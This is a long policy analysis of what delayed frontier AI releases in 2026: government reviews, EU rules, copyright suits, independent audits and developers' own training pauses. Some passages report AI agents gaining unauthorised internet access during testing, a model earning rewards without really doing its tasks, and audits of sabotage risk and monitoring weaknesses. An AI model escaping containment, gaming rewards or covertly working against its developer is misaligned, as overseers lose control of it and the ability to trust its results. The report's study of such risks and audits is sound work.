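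Six developers also signed a White House pledge on September 30 that focused on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In late October, a task force under Jay Clayton was still shaping the government's relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

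### The releases since August

The launch dates of the autumn's strongest models are public, but any review dates apparently are not. The table counts only days of delay visibly caused by a government action.

| Model | Known government action | Dates | Days lost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Export controls three days after launch | June 12 to July 1 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same controls | June 12 to at least June 26 | None, as it was never public; selected partners lost 14 or more |
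| GPT-5.6 | Request for a limited launch | June 26 to July 9 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None disclosed | Partners September 30; public October 13 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | None disclosed | Public before November 9 | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None disclosed | Public November 9 | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | None disclosed | Public by November 17 | Unknown |

An "unknown" delay is not necessarily zero. Officials said in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and all four autumn models were probably strong enough. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, so the government very likely reviewed it in some way before November 9. There is no public information on how long any review lasted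 or whether Anthropic had wanted to launch sooner.

Partners had Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days before its public release, the same as GPT-5.6. This is consistent with the order's sequence, in which the government gets access first, then partners, then the public. But Google might have released the model to partners first even without the order, as part of an ordinary commercial rollout.

Release dates give weak, indirect evidence of how long reviews held up models. In the 131 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6 on July 9, OpenAI released at least two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If all other work had stopped during a 30-day review of each, OpenAI would have had only 71 days to finish both. That is possible if most of the work was already done, but reviews more likely ran alongside development or were short. The dates don't rule out that each model reached the public several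 weeks late.

The reviewers may also have a heavy load. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both got the full 30 days immediately before launch, the two reviews overlapped by at least three weeks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the testing would have. A shortage of qualified testers could keep a review from finishing within a developer's schedule. No public account so far describes a queue for testing.

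### Public sales stopped, but most other work continued

The request about GPT-5.6 was about customer access, and no reports suggest that officials asked OpenAI to stop training models or to stop using GPT-5.6 internally. The executive order's 30-day period also applies before release to outsiders, and the order has no rule on internal deployment. OpenAI could therefore use GPT-5.6 to help develop its next model throughout the 13 days.

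The directive against Anthropic also barred the company's own foreign-national employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reports that many of Anthropic's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs. The directive is the only known US action of 2026 that restricted a frontier developer's internal use of its own model. It apparently did not stop training, and it left Anthropic's older models available to everyone.

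METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI assistance. This gives a rough upper limit on the harm to research. Without that assistance, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of 40%. Over 19 days, that comes to 7.6 days of progress, or about 0.3 points on Epoch's index. The real loss was probably well below this, because foreign employees could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the directive did not apply to their American colleagues, and METR studied a period when Anthropic's models were more capable.

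Both companies also devoted staff time to the reviews. Anthropic sent three senior technical staff to meet the Commerce Department, and a source told Fox Business that virtual meetings took place daily. Anthropic has since promised to assign technical staff to government test periods and to give government researchers a "significant compute allocation". Neither company has said how many staff hours or chips the reviews take. If those staff and chips would otherwise have gone to the next model, review can slow development even when it doesn't delay a launch.

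### Is voluntary review approval in practice?

The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. After the report of a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House had posted in June that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. An article in Just Security supports the denial on legal grounds, arguing that a mandatory permit system would need a basis in statute, which the order does not claim, and that courts would quickly block a system without one.

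Critics on the right and the left think the companies have little real choice. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. The liberal Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion in August. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threaten every later developer, and warns that a president could use secret rules to reward friends and punish enemies.

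The Commerce Department could impose export controls on Fable without breaching the order, although the Center also sees the controls as a stark contradiction of it. The order's denial of licensing power applies only to "this section", and a later clause preserves the authority that other laws, including export-control law, give federal agencies. This weakens Just Security's reassurance, because officials do not need a new permit system that a court might strike down if threatening to use an existing power is enough. It is uncertain whether that power extends to recalling a commercial AI model, because Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls within three weeks.

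OpenAI's explanation of its choice supports the critics. The company called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability", though it had been ready to launch to everyone that day. Accepting a delay speeds up a wide release only if refusing would risk a longer delay. But in the same announcement, OpenAI also gave the model's jump in capability as a reason for a phased release, so caution may have played a part.

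On balance, the critics are right about June and July. For the most capable models, the government's consent worked much like a license, although it did not issue one. It is unclear whether the same was true of the autumn releases, because no developer has said publicly that officials objected to a launch date.

A licensing law would normally set a deadline for the decision and allow an appeal. The informal system can be quicker, as it was for GPT-5.6, whose 13-day hold was less than half of the 30 days in the order. But it gives companies no guaranteed deadline, and on June 12 Anthropic could not tell its customers how long Fable 5 would be unavailable. If a developer launched a model against officials' wishes and faced no penalty, that would be good evidence that review is voluntary, but no developer is known to have tried this since the suspension.

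## How does doubt about what a rule means cause delay?

A company can delay a product because its lawyers cannot tell what a rule requires, even when no official is reviewing the product. The clearest examples come from the European Union, where Apple, Meta and Google have launched AI products late or not at all.

### From a vague term to a late product

Doubt starts when a rule's wording fits several readings. The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", roughly those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) asked whether that included OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), or even GPT-2 (2019).

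Large fines make it expensive to misread a rule. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law, requires the biggest platforms, called gatekeepers, to give rivals access on equal terms. The maximum fine for a first breach is 10% of worldwide turnover, which is $40 billion for a company with $400 billion in yearly revenue, roughly Apple's size.

Suppose the company's lawyers then see a 1% chance of the maximum fine, which makes the expected cost of launching now $400 million. If guidance due in five months would remove that risk, waiting is cheaper unless the product would earn more than $80 million a month in Europe. In general, waiting is cheaper when *pF* is greater than *gm*, where *p* is the chance of the fine, *F* its size, *g* the monthly profit from launching and *m* the number of months until guidance arrives.

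The result depends heavily on which fine the lawyers have in mind. The Commission's first DMA fine against Apple, in April 2025, was €500 million. A 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of €5 million, and few companies would hold back a major product to avoid it. But lawyers have reason to focus on the maximum fine, since their employer will blame them for a fine and probably won't notice the sales it lost by holding back a product.

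The company may then hold the product back, or launch a version without the doubtful part, until someone settles the question.

### Who can settle the question

A regulator can sometimes reduce this doubt by clarifying the rule. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³, meets that test, but GPT-2 does not. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the Commission can issue a "specification decision" setting out what a gatekeeper must do, through a procedure meant to take six months. The Commission says such a decision carries no fine because it doesn't judge whether the company has complied. The think tank Bruegel (2026) expected a decision on rival AI services' access to Google's Android by July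 27, 2026.

A regulator's guidance is only its interpretation of a rule, and a court can reject it. Apple's *The Digital Markets Act’s impacts on EU users* (2025) complains that companies must follow the Commission's interpretation before the courts rule, which can take months or years, and that this interpretation keeps changing. In its submission to the law's first review, Apple (2025) asked for repeal or, failing that, an independent agency that would apply the text predictably. The Commission said it had no intention of repealing the law (Fortune, 2025).

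Under American copyright law, no agency can give developers a binding answer on whether they may train on books without permission, so they have to wait for judges to decide. By contrast, the threshold for US pre-release review is classified, and officials could end outsiders' doubt about it by publishing it.

### AI products that reached Europe late

| Product | Law at issue | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU | Delay |
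|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Data protection | March 21, 2023 | July 13, 2023 | 114 days |
| Meta AI assistant | Data protection | April 18, 2024 (wide launch) | March 20, 2025 | 336 days |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | Data protection | September 25, 2024 | Not licensed to EU developers at launch | Open-ended |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone and iPad | DMA | October 28, 2024 | March 31, 2025 | 154 days |
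| Live Translation on Apple's AirPods | DMA | September 15, 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | DMA | Announced June 8, 2026 | Still absent on November 2, 2026 | Unknown |

None of the three companies mainly blamed the AI Act. Google had planned to bring Bard to the EU in June 2023, but Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched a month later, after agreeing to clearer notices and more user controls.

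Meta's case took much longer. In June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on the public posts of European adults. Meta paused, and said it could not launch its assistant in Europe without local data. That December the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, advised that a company's "legitimate interest" could justify such training under certain conditions. Meta began training on the posts on May 27, 2025, 347 days after the pause. This is a fairly clear example of doubt that guidance could end. But Meta had already launched the assistant in Europe in March with a model not trained on those posts, so it can't have needed them to launch.

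Apple first blamed "regulatory uncertainties" under the DMA for delaying its new AI features in Europe in June 2024, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, called the decision a "stunning" declaration that Apple was disabling competition, PocketGamer.biz's *EU* reports. Apple first released the features on October 28, 2024, in US English only, according to PPC Land. It brought them to European iPhones on March 31, 2025, the same day it added French, German, Italian and Spanish (Apple, 2025). The 154-day delay therefore affected only Europeans who would have used the features in English.

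The meaning of the rule was much less in doubt when Apple held back Live Translation. A March 2025 decision had specified which functions Apple must open to competitors' devices, and ICT Business' *Apple Blocks AirPods Real-Time Translation in the EU* reports that Apple disabled the feature because of that decision. Apple said data protection law played no part. Apple's *Live Translation on AirPods expands to the EU* (2025) attributes the delay to extra engineering work, so the remaining delay was the time needed to comply.

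Siri AI is harder to judge. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) says the Commission would make Apple give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control of other apps from the first day. Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI in Europe while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

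The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nothing in the DMA prohibits new products and that the decision was "Apple’s and Apple’s only". He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Commission also said Apple could not develop a solution that met EU standards.

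The two sides agree on most of the facts. Apple knew that the Commission wanted equal access from launch, but objected to the cost and the security risk. They were disputing a demand Apple understood, though a court could still find that the Commission had misread the law. Apple's security concern is reasonable, because an assistant that can read messages and make purchases is a valuable target for hackers. Its record on access is less reassuring. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) cites a finding by the Free Software Foundation Europe that none of 56 formal requests under the DMA had led Apple to develop a new solution.

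Apple may also be using the law as an excuse for an unfinished product. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), mobiFlip suspects that Siri AI was not ready, because many languages were missing even from the test version, and guesses that Europeans will get it in spring 2027. Apple's chief executive and the EU's technology commissioner held "constructive" talks on June 30 (Stanciuc, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, 2026), and mobiFlip reports that the mood had improved further by autumn.

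Markeviciute (2026) writes that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU, but these delays affect only one market, and there is little sign that they delayed development. Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, which the disputed access rules do not cover. Regnier pointed out that Google powers the assistant, and Google already offers its own Gemini in Europe. Meta's training pause came closest to affecting development, because it took away data as well as customers. But Meta released its next generation of models, Llama 4, in April 2025, before it had started training on European posts.

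### Did developers wait for the AI Act's guidance?

The AI Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the Code of Practice. The final text appeared on July 10, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties took effect. The guidelines on which models were covered came eight days after the Code. If doubt about these rules held up frontier models, developers would likely have launched fewer of them that spring and summer, or kept them out of Europe.

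As far as public records show, developers neither delayed frontier models to wait for the Code nor rushed to release them before the duties began. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, while the Code was overdue. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, five days after the duties began. Launching a week earlier would have given OpenAI two more years to bring GPT-5 into compliance, so the company does not seem to have rushed to beat the deadline. No developer is known to have said that it held back a frontier model to wait for the Code.

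The late guidance probably mattered so little because the risk was low. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, and successive drafts had shown providers most of what was coming. The largest developers also had no doubt that the law covered them. Caputo's question about GPT-3 matters to a small company training a modest model, but a developer training with more than 10²⁵ operations is far above any plausible threshold. Meta refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainty, but it had already excluded EU developers from some of its models because of data protection law.

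The EU later moved its rules for "high-risk" uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, but the duties on frontier models kept their original dates. It postponed the rules partly because the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The postponement spares those companies a deadline they could not have prepared for properly, but it also leaves them without settled standards for longer.

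### Copyright: years of doubt, few visible delays

Authors and publishers began suing AI developers over training data in 2023. No appeals court has yet decided whether training a generative model on copyrighted work is "fair use", the American exception that allows some copying without permission. If doubt alone slowed development, this legal doubt should have slowed it.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training AI models on copyrighted books without permission is fair use. William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the writers suing the company had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. He wrote that training without permission would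 be illegal in many circumstances.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on case summaries from its competitor Westlaw. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) explains that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether fair use covers training generative models.

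In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. A jury could have awarded up to $150,000 for each wilful infringement, or $72 billion in all, which explains why Anthropic settled even though it had won on the question of training. The agreement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw or retrain any model.

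Training became more expensive, but there is little sign that it slowed. Well before the ruling, Anthropic had switched to buying and scanning books, which cost many millions of dollars. The settlement equalled about 12% of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in September 2025, and the company released three new models by the end of November. METR found that Anthropic's progress was faster in 2026 than before.

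Some effects would not show up in release dates or be visible to outsiders. Developers may have left out useful data, or used engineers' time to trace where files came from. Other developers can also learn little about the law from the settlement, because it sets no precedent. A judge could still order a company to destroy a model trained on infringing copies, though no US court is known to have done this to a frontier developer. Rebuilding the model would take months of computing.

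### Are clear rules faster?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that uncertainty often slows companies more than the rules themselves do. He writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that developers can move faster under shared rules that are set early and have clear steps than under "sporadic, unpredictable enforcement", because they can plan around a known timetable.

Much of his evidence comes from other industries. He cites a fall in the median US review time for new drugs from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. That reform also made drug companies pay fees that funded more reviewers, so clearer rules can't explain the whole drop. He also presents a survey as early data on AI regulation, but it asked investors about digital assets.

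His Chinese example is more relevant. Baidu waited about half a year for approval of Ernie Bot, mostly before China had a procedure in force. By September 4, 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, 11 companies had reportedly received approval. Abiri writes that once the paperwork was standardised, most leading models cleared the process within weeks. Baidu's competitors may have benefited from its wait, and a company that never had to ask permission would have been faster still. But if a government requires approval, a known procedure seems clearly better than an improvised one.

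Meta's training pause also supports his argument. Meta might have started training months earlier if the European regulators had issued their opinion before June 2024. The directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline with 90 minutes' notice is an example of the enforcement he warns about.

Apple's later cases count against his view, because a clearer rule did not bring a quicker launch. The Commission's demands created engineering work for Apple on Live Translation, and Apple has so far refused to launch Siri AI on iPhones under those demands. Complying with a clear rule can take longer than interpreting a vague one, especially if the company thinks the clear rule is wrong.

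Copyright suggests that doubt about a rule does not always cause delay by itself. Developers kept training models through more than three years of unsettled law because nobody had to approve the training first, and because they would have lost their place at the frontier if they had stopped. Apple could leave a feature out of Europe and still sell iPhones there, but a frontier developer that waited for the courts would have had no competitive model to sell anywhere.

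## How much time and staff does an independent audit take?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have postponed a launch to let an independent auditor finish. Outside experts have mostly had a few days or weeks with a model before launch, or have published longer reviews afterwards. Thorough audits take months, so a rule that made developers wait for one could delay launches far more than current laws do.

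### What an auditor examines

Testing a single model means giving it tasks and recording what it does, for example whether it can write working code for a cyberattack. An audit also checks whether the company's claims about its own safety are true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out the fullest proposal for such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for evaluators that would be hired to carry out audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the demand for them.

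Under the proposal, the auditor examines the models and their safeguards, such as filters on what users may ask. The auditor also examines security, including how well the company protects a model's trained parameters from theft, and checks records of chip use, which can reveal undisclosed training runs. Finally, the auditor reviews governance, including who may approve a launch and whether they follow the company's written rules in practice.

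A test of one model can be correct and still mislead people about the company. The public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. Engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues call mistaken conclusions of this kind "abstraction errors" and conclude that auditors should assess the company as a whole. Auditors then need internal documents, logs and interviews as well as access to the model, which is why a company audit takes so much longer than a test of one model.

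### Four levels of assurance

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are rough estimates, and the dates for the upper two levels were conditional on large investments starting soon after January 2026.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
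| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; training logs; records of chip use; interviews across the company | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

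At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers.

Leading developers can easily afford an audit, since a $1 million audit costs 0.2% as much as a $500 million training run. But under the proposal, any model within a year of the best counts as frontier, and a small company could build one. An AAL-1 audit would take 3% to 6% of the revenue of a company earning $10 million a year, compared with about 0.1% for one earning $500 million. According to the proposal, if audits stay voluntary, the developers that accept them will bear costs that less careful rivals avoid.

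The other danger is a bad audit. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a company in a hurry will prefer one who finishes in a week to one who wants three months. To keep audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise", Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, accreditation, and a body that oversees auditors and can disqualify them, like the one that already oversees American accounting firms.

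### What real engagements have taken

Most testing before launch is too short to reach even the lowest level of audit. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, which was long enough, but government testers had a week or less with Claude Opus 4.6, which was too short.

METR's reviews of Anthropic are more in-depth. The first, published in October 2025, examined the company's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly works against its developer. METR discloses that Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a critical draft review by Anthropic's own staff, written answers and interviews. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits.

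The reviews of Opus 4.6 came out after customers had the model. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's sabotage report, received a revised version on March 3 and published its review on March 12, 29 days after the date of the first version. On May 8, it published a review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk from automated research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had judged the model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. The reviewers relied partly on their impressions of Opus 4.6 in public use, which they could not have done before launch.

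METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the best-documented case of how much time and staff a deep review takes. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff for 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks of work.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same project, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. By then, a developer on a four-month cycle would have nearly finished its next model.

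| Engagement | Length | Evaluator's staff | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, 2026 | Three weeks | One person | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | About 2.5 full-time | Internal data, interviews and a private version of the risk report |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Four months | Six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records |

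None of these three engagements was a condition for releasing a model. METR reports that even the shortest one found several new vulnerabilities, so a few weeks of one expert's time can produce useful findings on a narrow question. Apollo plans 24 person-months of work, almost four times as much as in METR's 11-week assessment. It will check whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

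### The December 31 deadline

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced in a statement on X the first deadlines for the safety pledge that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in September. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, had agreed on the dates with the companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

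Companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, none for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 30 and release a model the next day. The commitments are also voluntary, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the dates carries no penalty. In the short run, the larger burden may fall on a company's own safety staff, who would probably have to help with all five commitments within two months.

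Anthropic and OpenAI had already done most of their hiring of auditors. In October Anthropic cited the September pledge when it announced that it was giving METR access, and in November OpenAI said its agreements with four outside assessors fulfilled the pledge. Google and Meta have also worked with METR, but had not necessarily hired an auditor. Any signatory starting from nothing on December 3 had 28 days to find one.

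### Where the bottleneck lies

Funding is unlikely to limit audits at the largest companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, enough for 400 audits at $1 million each, though much of it will presumably go to training people and building tools.

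Computing power does not seem to be the main limit either, as long as the developer provides it. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the 11-week assessment, and OpenAI has promised Apollo the computing power it needs for independent tests. But this makes auditors depend on the company they are auditing.

If the six signatories each released three models a year, and every release got an audit as large as METR's 11-week assessment, the 18 audits would take 495 person-weeks, or only about 11 people working full-time. These auditors must understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies, and few organisations employ such people. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, a few dozen more specialists would make a large difference.

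Extra auditors would help much less if they all had to work in the last week before launch. Fitting METR's assessment into one week would take about 28 people, each of whom would first have to learn how the company works. Some experiments also have to be run in sequence, no matter how many people are available. Apollo could not assess Opus 4.6 because it had too little time, and the simplest fix would have been earlier access.

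Access also takes time to negotiate. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls short of the promise. Apollo, for example, gets selected material, and can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Since there are no agreed standards for access or reporting, each company and evaluator must negotiate their own terms.

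The time a developer's own staff spend on an audit is the hardest part to measure, and no company has published the hours. If METR's 15 interviews each took an employee two hours, including preparation, they took 30 hours in all, less than one person's working week. Finding documents, answering written questions and deciding what to redact probably took much longer. METR thanked employees at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies covered in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for "substantial effort" on a process with no established template.

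For now, late access and unsettled terms seem to limit audits more than the number of auditors does. That could change as companies admit more evaluators, because several teams may want answers from the same few experts. Shared standards would help with both problems, since a developer could prepare one set of documents for all evaluators.

### Auditing while the model is still in training

An auditor can start before a model is finished, because much of an audit concerns things that change slowly, such as security, how managers make decisions, and the company's testing methods. Brundage and colleagues propose examining these periodically, automatically monitoring things that change quickly, and adding reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Each finding would lapse once the facts behind it changed.

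Auditing during training could keep most of the work from delaying the launch. If a 12-week audit starts when the model is finished and the launch must wait for it, customers get the model 12 weeks late, which is about 3.2 points of progress on Epoch AI's trend. If auditors do 11 weeks of the work during training, only a week of checks on the final version remains. They can do those checks while the developer runs its own safety tests, so the audit need not delay the launch.

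Evaluators want to start early more for safety than for speed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. Such tests also reveal little about the company's monitoring or its response to warning signs.

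Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators internal access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six employees of METR, an evaluator, also have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, another evaluator.

Some delay would remain. If the developer changes the model in the last week, the auditors may have to repeat tests. If they find a serious flaw, the launch may have to wait for a repair, though that delay is due to the flaw, which the developer might have found anyway. A permanent team of auditors also asks researchers questions all year, including in their busiest weeks.

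### Can an auditor who works inside the company stay independent?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also thinks it has too few people and, more importantly, that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a regulator.

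Payment raises a similar doubt. METR took no payment for its 11-week assessment, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the company and be protected from retaliation. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have trouble meeting the first condition.

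METR's published work contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's models might have crossed the early-warning threshold, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. But Anthropic's redactions limited the evidence METR could publish, so readers must take much of its reasoning on trust. The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.

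Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can criticise a launch but cannot stop one, and Anthropic could end its access. That lack of authority is also why METR's presence takes so little of Anthropic's time. An auditor whose approval the company needed would be a stronger check, but could again make launches wait for the final part of the audit.

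## How much delay comes from developers' own decisions and technical trouble?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their training for weeks, although no authority had told them to. Several of these halts interrupted development, whereas the government holds of June mostly kept models from customers while development continued. Other developers have lost weeks or months to disappointing models, unsuitable chips and power cuts.

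### OpenAI stopped training twice

Most of the summer's halts followed incidents in which AI agents being tested gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models meant for release.

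OpenAI described this pause on August 18, but it began in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). Sam Altman had mentioned a training pause by July 30, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many experiments with Astra, then unreleased, were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how large these were.

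It did give a figure for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If running the model took all the computing power used in training, a 70-day training run on a fixed number of chips would take 84 days with monitoring. Monitoring could then cause as long a delay as the two-week pause, and would do so again on every run unless OpenAI bought more chips.

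OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra. It announced the delay on August 7 and, according to Fortune (2026), began rolling out the model in early September. The delay was therefore at most about four weeks, and possibly much less, since OpenAI had not published a release date.

The second halt was shorter but broader. After another agent got onto the internet on September 20, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on October 1, so the halt lasted up to 11 days. Kahn's date of September 20 is more likely right than the September 2 given in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, because he was writing that same week and the company had just said the incident happened the previous weekend.

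By then, losing internal use meant losing a lot of research. Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If agents did three quarters of the research and nothing replaced them, losing them for 11 days would set progress back about eight days. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the halt covered only the most capable models.

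### Anthropic's smaller interruptions

Anthropic had already interrupted its own work before the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning (RL) on Claude Mythos Preview in February because the model had started to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments (the tasks and scoring systems used in this training) for about a month while engineers rebuilt the software behind them. The engineers found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

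It is hard to say whether these were safety delays or ordinary repairs. A model that cheats on coding tasks is both a safety risk and a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might have done the same.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining and RL. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. After the July incidents, the company paused its riskier RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by August 31.

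Gizmodo reports that Anthropic announced in early April that it was restricting Mythos Preview over cybersecurity concerns. The public got a "Mythos-class model", as Mowshowitz calls it in *AI #172*, when Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9. The wait of about nine weeks was more than three times as long as the government later kept Fable 5 offline, and it put customers about 2.4 points behind on Epoch AI's trend. The restriction affected only the release of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could use the model in its own work throughout.

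### Six weeks without pretraining

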